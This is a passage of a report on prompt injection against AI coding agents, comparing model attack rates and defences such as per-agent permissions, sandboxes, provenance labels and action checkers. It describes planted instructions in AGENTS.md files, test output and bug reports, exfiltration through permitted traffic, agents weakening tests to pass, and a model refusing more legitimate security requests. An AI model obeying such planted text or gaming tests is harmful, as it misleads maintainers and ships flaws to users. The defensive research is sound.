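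Anthropic publishes separate results for coding. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards outside the model. The same model did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking switched on. Without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 per cent.

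The agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding had a success rate of 0.41 per cent against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. There were 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41 per cent could be the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, which would mean the model was extremely resistant. It could also be an average over all attempts, in which case attacks could have succeeded at least once in more than half the scenarios, if the attempts were independent.

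The difference between the zero for Opus 4.6 and the 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8 could come from a stronger attacker or harder scenarios, so the later model was not necessarily weaker.

Progress within one company is not always steady. Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on tests of coding safety. Since Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5 on coding injections, Mythos Preview probably did better than Fable 5. But on Gray Swan's external benchmark, Mythos 5 had the best result of any model up to then.

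Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. But it reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An outsider's text can contain such a claim, which could still mislead a model that scores well on an injection test.

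OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which reports that OpenAI found a decline in jailbreak resistance and adjusted how the new models handle high-risk requests. The decline shows that a new model can lose protection that an older one had, so maintainers who switch models should repeat their own tests. Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, however, and resistance to injection may not have fallen.

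### What a filter costs

The text that a coding pipeline's filter checks is full of harmless instructions, from installation guides to reviewers' comments. Messages between agents are mostly instructions too, and blocking them would stop the work. Even a filter that blocked only hidden text addressed to an AI would mostly interfere with projects that use it to coordinate their own agents.

Attackers benefit when injections resemble harmless text. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections were not obviously harmful or obviously meant to override the user. A stricter classifier would catch more of them but also flag more harmless text, and the classifiers in the study already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

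Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate produces many false alarms for each one. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each attack. The true ratio would be lower, because their count leaves out attacks in plain view, and a project under attack would receive far more hostile text than average. But even if attacks were a hundred times as common, the filter would raise about 330 false alarms for each one.

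False alarms also become more likely as an agent reads more text. An agent may read 100 harmless pieces of text during one job. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and if the errors were independent, about 63 per cent of clean jobs would trigger at least one alarm. The maintainers would then have to stop the job, check the alarms by hand, or let the agent continue without the flagged passage. If that passage is the error message the agent was asked to investigate, the agent can't do the job.

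Chatbots are easier to screen than agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a model without memory takes one input and returns one output, so a filter at each end covers everything. An agent also remembers, uses tools and exchanges messages with other agents. Chu argues that a control in one layer of such a system can't detect an attack that stays in another. For example, a library can write an AGENTS.md file during the build, as one did in NVIDIA's test, and if the maintainers screen only bug reports, their filter never receives that file. They could screen every channel, but each extra filter would add false alarms.

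Stricter instructions and training can have a similar drawback, as the list of forbidden actions did in the CARI experiments. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious security requests in Claude Code much more reliably, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Although these refusals concern the user's own requests and not planted text, they would still be a nuisance for a security agent, which constantly has to make legitimate security requests.

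A filter has an advantage beyond its catch rate because it can log the text it flags, whereas an agent may ignore an injection without reporting it. Maintainers could see from the log that somebody is trying variations on the same attack, even if the filter misses the version that finally works.

### How low does the rate have to be?

The falling attack success rates can support the view that prompt injection is becoming a manageable risk, like fraud or spam. The best models now resist nearly all attacks in their makers' tests, attackers in the competition knew more than a stranger normally would, and old attack texts seldom work on strong models. People have found few attacks on GitHub, and most of the recent models ignored them.

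The opposing view is that any attack success rate above zero is too high if an attacker can retry. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low rates matter for agents that process thousands of outside texts a day. In their competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants kept finding new attacks even against the most resistant models.

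The results for Claude Opus 4.5 give some support to each view. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, an average of more than 300 per scenario, and it resisted every attempt in 24 of the 37 scenarios. But at least one attempt succeeded in each of the other 13, more than a third of the total, even though the overall success rate was only 0.5 per cent. Maintainers who know only that average can't tell which group their own pipeline belongs to.

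The average also understates the chances of an attacker who has already found a text that works, perhaps on a private copy of the project's reviewer, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. The 0.5 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to find a working attack.

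The more optimistic view is therefore reasonable for casual attackers, who reuse old texts or try once and move on. A strong model makes a large difference against them, and the maintainers should use one for every agent that reads a stranger's text, including the agent that only labels issues. That view is much less convincing for an open-source project with a determined opponent, because a low published attack success rate is poor evidence that a rehearsed attack will fail.

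## Can the pipeline be built so that a misled agent does little harm?

If a rehearsed attack gets past the model and its filters, the damage depends on what the misled agent can do. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in the prompt or in an agent's profile doesn't remove any of those abilities. Designers can instead enforce limits in ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in the text it handles.

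### Permissions for each role

In Codex and Claude Code, the agents in a session normally start with the same permissions. Those permissions have to cover everything any agent needs, so an agent that only runs tests may also be able to edit the code.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that gives each agent its own permissions. Before any agent opens the repository, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. An ordinary program turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on the job's permissions. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, the program gives it permissions only within that limit and checks every action against them.

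In the main CapScope example, an attacker plants a message in the test output telling the agent that runs the tests to replace a signing key in the source code. That agent has no permission to write files, so CapScope blocks the edit. A policy shared by all the agents would have to allow it, because another agent needs to change source files to fix the bug.

The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. An orchestrator delegated work to a runner, a patcher and a verifier, all using the model Qwen3.5-Flash. The planted instruction appeared in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. Each row of the table covers 75 runs.

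| Permissions | Runs in which the planted action took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the job, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the planted actions were ordinary project work. Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, so the agents remained easy to mislead but could do much less harm.

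All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can succeed when a permission is wider than the subtask needs, or when the planted text influences the subtask itself, so that the program grants what the attacker wants. The laundering that Triedman and colleagues described could exploit this. The runner can't change the key, but it can report that the key needs changing, and the orchestrator may assign the change to the patcher. CapScope would allow the edit because it falls within the limit for the whole job.

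CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because blocked agents kept trying. Of its seven failed repairs, two failed because the predicted limit was too narrow, and three passed their tests but ran out of time. A large change to an unfamiliar project would probably be harder to predict than these small repairs.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permissions change during the job. A model writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, such as allowing a messaging tool to contact only one person. It can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval. This addresses a criticism in *Extending the Formalism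 and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax its restrictions.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark for agents that use tools. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The test setup automatically approved every added permission, to imitate a careless user.

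Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialist agents for tasks such as email, banking and travel. A single policy for the whole group stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that had previously worked. The CapScope experiment suggests that a shared policy would work less well in a coding pipeline, where the attacker may want an edit that some agent legitimately needs to make.

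### Isolation and outgoing traffic

Permission checks cover the agent's own actions but not everything a permitted program does. For example, running a project's tests means running the project's code, some of which a stranger may have written. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, therefore recommends that agents work in a sandbox, with no outgoing connections the task doesn't need and short-lived credentials that cover only that task. These limits break up the lethal trifecta, because an agent can't leak a password that isn't on its machine.

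Sandboxes have also had flaws. Techzine reports that Pillar Security found seven across four AI coding assistants, and most of the flaws have since been fixed.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tested isolation against an attacker who already controls the agent completely. Many existing checks are weak because they approve a name, such as a file path, while the action affects whatever that name leads to. Commey's design, ZTAC, confines the agent to a sandbox whose only exit is a separate program, the broker. The broker identifies the exact file, program or network address a request would affect, then decides whether to allow it on that basis.

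Commey ran 74 attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. A list of permitted tools let 66 through, and adding a command sandbox like those in current products reduced that to 56. ZTAC let 2 through and held 14 for a person to review, so the result depends partly on that person's judgement.

Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to an address that the policy allowed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a sandbox permits outgoing email and a hijacked agent puts the stolen data in a plausible message. A coder that downloads packages needs some outgoing connection, so restricting traffic reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and keeping secrets off the coder's machine is more reliable.

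ZTAC added only a few milliseconds to a simple request. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 full workflows, which suggests that a low failure rate on single steps can become a high one over a whole job. Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks and found eight flaws in the prototype, so an outside attacker might find more.

Agents with different permissions also need separate folders and caches, as the flaw in Cline's workflows showed.

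### One agent reads, another acts

Some model has to read the stranger's bug report. The maintainers could give that job to an agent with no dangerous tools and pass only its summary to the agents that act.

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) split an email assistant running GPT-5-mini into separate agents to limit the harm a misled agent could do. One agent read the messages and could only store a summary, while another could send email but never saw the originals. They tested this design on 649 attacks that had worked against a single agent.

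| Design | Attacks that succeeded, of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that must put its summary into fixed fields | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents, fixed fields | 0 |

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the defence works. Each of the 649 attacks had worked once against the single agent, and some might have failed on a second try without any defence. Nobody had written them to survive summarising, either. In the strongest design, 63.7 per cent of the summaries still contained material from the injection. The second agent didn't act on it, but an attacker who knew the design could try to get text into the summary that the agent would act on. Cheng and Tsao did not test such attacks, or report how well the two agents did their ordinary work.

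Email is also an easier case than software repair, because an assistant asked for a summary has no reason to write to a stranger, whereas a coder is supposed to change the code in response to a bug report. The separation would protect the library best if the reader passed on very little, such as a version number and an error type chosen from a list. Each free-text field lets whoever wrote the bug report pass instructions to the next agent.

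### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues from 2025, combines this separation with a record of provenance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the plan needs.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
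4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The planning model never receives the untrusted text, so an instruction in that text can't add a step to the plan. The labels deal with a subtler attack, in which the steps are correct but the attacker changes a value they use, such as the address an email is sent to.

This suits jobs that can be planned in advance. Debugging seldom can be, because the coder's next step depends on the error it sees. Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL was evaluated on web and email agents, not coding agents.

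*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the planner develop its plan as it works. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planner only a placeholder. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy can let the planner see it and still act. If the planner reads the text itself, FIDES treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted and can block actions with serious consequences.

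With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, along with a simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
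| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent that also has the checks. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, its advantage over the checked basic agent grew to 16 per cent, so the drop from an unprotected agent might be smaller with current models than it was with GPT-4o.

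The absence of successful injections also does not rule out false summaries. Planted text can still make the quarantined model write one, and this breaks no policy if the agent calls the same tools as before. In the library's pipeline, a false account of the bug could lead to a harmful fix without any forbidden action.

Labels could be especially useful where work passes between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each piece of data keep a label showing its origin through every handover. In the attack by He and colleagues, such a label could have shown Codex's permission reviewer that the request came from a repository, not from the user.

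The tags have to be reliable, however. Some systems analyse the record of the agent's run afterwards to work out what influenced an action. *APEX* (2026) argues that the attacker's text has already shaped that record. CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this problem by labelling data as it arrives, but somebody must decide beforehand which sources to trust.

### Checking each action before it runs

Liu, Han and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Blocking at the Boundary* that a simple rule blocking any action an outsider's text could have influenced would have blocked 84 to 100 per cent of the actions that did not advance an attack. Agents constantly use outside information for legitimate reasons, so a useful check has to judge whether the influence was legitimate.

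AgentVisor, by Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), keeps outside text away from the model that makes this judgement. The checking model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a condensed history and the proposed action. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the purpose follows from the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient are correct. If the action fails a check, the model returns the reason and the agent gets one chance to correct the action.

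Ying and colleagues report that with AgentVisor, attacks succeeded 0.65 per cent of the time and ordinary performance fell by 1.45 per cent. When there was no attack, tasks took about 1.4 times as long as they did without the defence. The low success rate partly reflects weak attacks. With GPT-4o, six of the seven kinds of indirect attack succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time even without a defence. The best evidence for AgentVisor is its result against the seventh kind, where it cut the success rate from 45.14 to 0.69 per cent.

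In a test under indirect attack, agents completed 66.67 per cent of their users' tasks when they could correct a rejected action, and 13.33 per cent when the checker only blocked it. But AgentVisor runs the corrected action without checking it again, so an agent that is still misled could do harm at that step. It would also be hard to judge whether an edit is a sensible response to an error message if the checker has no access to that message.

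Liu, Han and colleagues let their checker read the outside text. It splits a proposed action into parts and examines what supplied each value and what guided each decision. It must quote its evidence, and a program verifies that the quotations are real. The checker blocks an action if an outsider's text changed an important part of it without authority or in conflict with other evidence.

The test used 479 pairs of recorded runs by Claude Code and Codex, each pair consisting of an attacked run and a clean one. The attacks worked over several steps while the agent carried on with its main task. Each of the 3,112 actions in the test could affect the outside world, make a lasting change or deliver a result. In the table, "other actions" are those that did not advance the attack.

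| Agent and checking model | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked in code review | Other actions blocked in code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, checked by Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 6% | 78% | 23% |
| Claude Code, checked by GPT-5.5 | 89% | 22% | 76% | 43% |
| Codex, checked by Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 8% | 71% | 4% |
| Codex, checked by GPT-5.5 | 68% | 14% | 33% | 9% |

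With Sonnet 5, the strongest earlier method blocked only 44 to 47 per cent of harmful actions and also blocked 16 to 33 per cent of harmless ones. The new checker did worse at code review than overall, often because it failed to connect a misleading final message with a report the attack had already corrupted. The maintainers' reviewer also ends its work with a message.

With Sonnet 5, the checker would have interrupted 5 to 7 per cent of the clean runs that changed something, and withheld a finished result in 8 to 14 per cent of clean runs. Liu, Han and colleagues worked from recordings, so they couldn't show whether a blocked agent would recover or find another way to do the harm. They also didn't test text aimed at the checker, which is a serious gap because the checker reads what the attacker wrote.

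### Four defences in one system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy combined several of these measures in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator coordinated agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tested 14 kinds of attack, using 50 texts for each. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest attack success rate among the three models.

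The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, grouped by route or target. The averages in the last column weight each of the 14 kinds of attack equally.

| Defence | User input (3 kinds) | Tool output (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signed messages with a provenance record | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
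| Screening of text entering or leaving an agent | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Tool access limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Their figures for each category give the same starting rate, but 3.2 per cent for the combination. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion that the combination worked far better than any single defence.

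A cryptographic signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show whether an outsider's text had misled the sender, because a misled planner would still sign the attacker's plan with its own valid key.

Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but a hijacked agent can sign them with its own. Their list of attacks includes a compromised agent that puts instructions in its output, so signatures alone can't explain why such attacks fell from 31 to 2.8 per cent. The test messages may have come from outside the signing process, or the provenance record may have helped, although Paul and Nandy describe only a rule that quarantines unsigned messages. Oddly, screening every message for instructions had no effect on attacks through messages.

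Signing prevents impersonation. An agent that required a signature would reject a stranger's copy of the public approval notes that Nakibly and Babo found.

The four defences added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7 per cent, to a job with 15 messages. The screening wrongly flagged harmless text 2.3 per cent of the time. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 29 per cent of clean 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm. The attack texts were fixed, so the 3.2 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

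### What human approval can stop

Human approval can stop attacks that automatic rules miss. When a person reviewed Progent's initial rules and every added permission, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of rule changes added permissions and so needed review.

An approval step has to be able to stop the action. Jarmak contrasts a gate that does this with a review that can end in rejection without blocking the action. Cline's approval rule for releases was the weaker kind because someone with the npm token could bypass it.

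An approval also has to apply to exactly what the person saw. If it covers a type of request, an agent could get approval for a harmless change and then use it for a different one. ZTAC ties each approval to one request and the files involved, and the approval expires after one use.

People can still approve bad changes. OWASP warns that reviewers focus on the change they asked for and overlook edits to other files, such as build settings and dependency lists. It calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding, though this is professional advice, not a measured result. Agents can also make tests pass by deleting or weakening them, so a maintainer who checks only that the tests passed may approve a broken program. False descriptions misled AI reviewers in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, and similar ones might also mislead a hurried person.

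Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who face many approval requests stop considering each one. ZTAC requested approval 8 times in 46 ordinary operations. At that rate, an agent that needs 120 operations to fix a bug would interrupt a maintainer about 21 times. Commey's operations may not be typical of everyday work, so the real number could be quite different.

CapScope took about five minutes per repair without human involvement, but a repair that needs a maintainer's approval could wait until the next morning. Approval can also save time. Bouras and colleagues point out that a user could reject the first planted action and end the repeated attempts that slowed CapScope down, but they didn't measure how long users take to decide or what they choose.

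These drawbacks are a reason to require only a few approvals, at points where a mistake would be hard to undo. In the small library, the maintainers would approve changes to configuration and build files, and every release. They would still have to read the code, but the agents would have found the bug, written the fix and run the tests.

### The library's pipeline with these limits

The maintainers could redesign their pipeline as follows. A new agent, the reader, handles the bug report so that the planner no longer does. "Never holds" lists the access that the surrounding software denies an agent, no matter what the agent requests.

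| Agent | Reads | May write | Never holds | What a successful injection could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The bug report, its comments and the log | A form with fixed fields | A shell, network access, any credential | Give a false account of the bug |
| Planner | The form, the source code, the maintainers' own configuration file | A plan within limits set for the job | A shell, the power to widen permissions | Send the coder to the wrong part of the program |
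| Coder | The plan, source files, approved documentation, error messages | The source files the job needs, in an isolated copy | Publishing credentials, open internet access, the right to change configuration, build or existing test files | Put a flaw in a file it is allowed to change |
| Reviewer | The code change, and only afterwards the explanation | Comments and a verdict | The right to edit or merge code | Approve a flaw or reject a good fix |
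| Tester | The change, the maintainers' tests and the results | New tests and a report | The right to edit the program, any real password | Write a misleading report or useless tests |
| Release agent | The verdict, the recorded test results, the version history | Release notes and a request to publish | The publishing credential | Write false notes or request a release too early |

A separate program without a language model holds the publishing credential. It publishes only the exact version that a maintainer has approved, and only if the automatic tests passed. The test software sends the result directly to this program, so a misled testing agent can't turn a failure into a pass. The release agent can only request publication, so it is no longer much use to an attacker as a confused deputy.

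The reader's form contains a version number, an error type from a fixed list and the names of files that must already exist. This protects the planner from most of the stranger's wording. The coder is more exposed because it has to reproduce the crash and read the errors, which may repeat text from the stranger's log. It therefore works in an isolated environment with no real secrets. Its configuration file comes from the maintainers' own branch, so the pipeline avoids the problem GitInject found and doesn't have to remove every Markdown file.

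Nobody has tested this combination. The results for CapScope and ZTAC suggest that it would be slower than the original pipeline and would sometimes fail to finish a legitimate repair. A library that gets a few bug reports a week could accept these drawbacks more easily than a project that gets hundreds a day.

It would also leave the stranger one promising attack. Suppose the bug report blames the crash on a check in the code that prevents a security problem. The reader passes on a plausible error and file name, the coder reproduces the crash and removes the check, and the existing tests pass because none covers the security problem. Every agent has stayed within its permissions, and the fix reaches users unless the reviewer or the maintainer who approves the release understands why the check was there.
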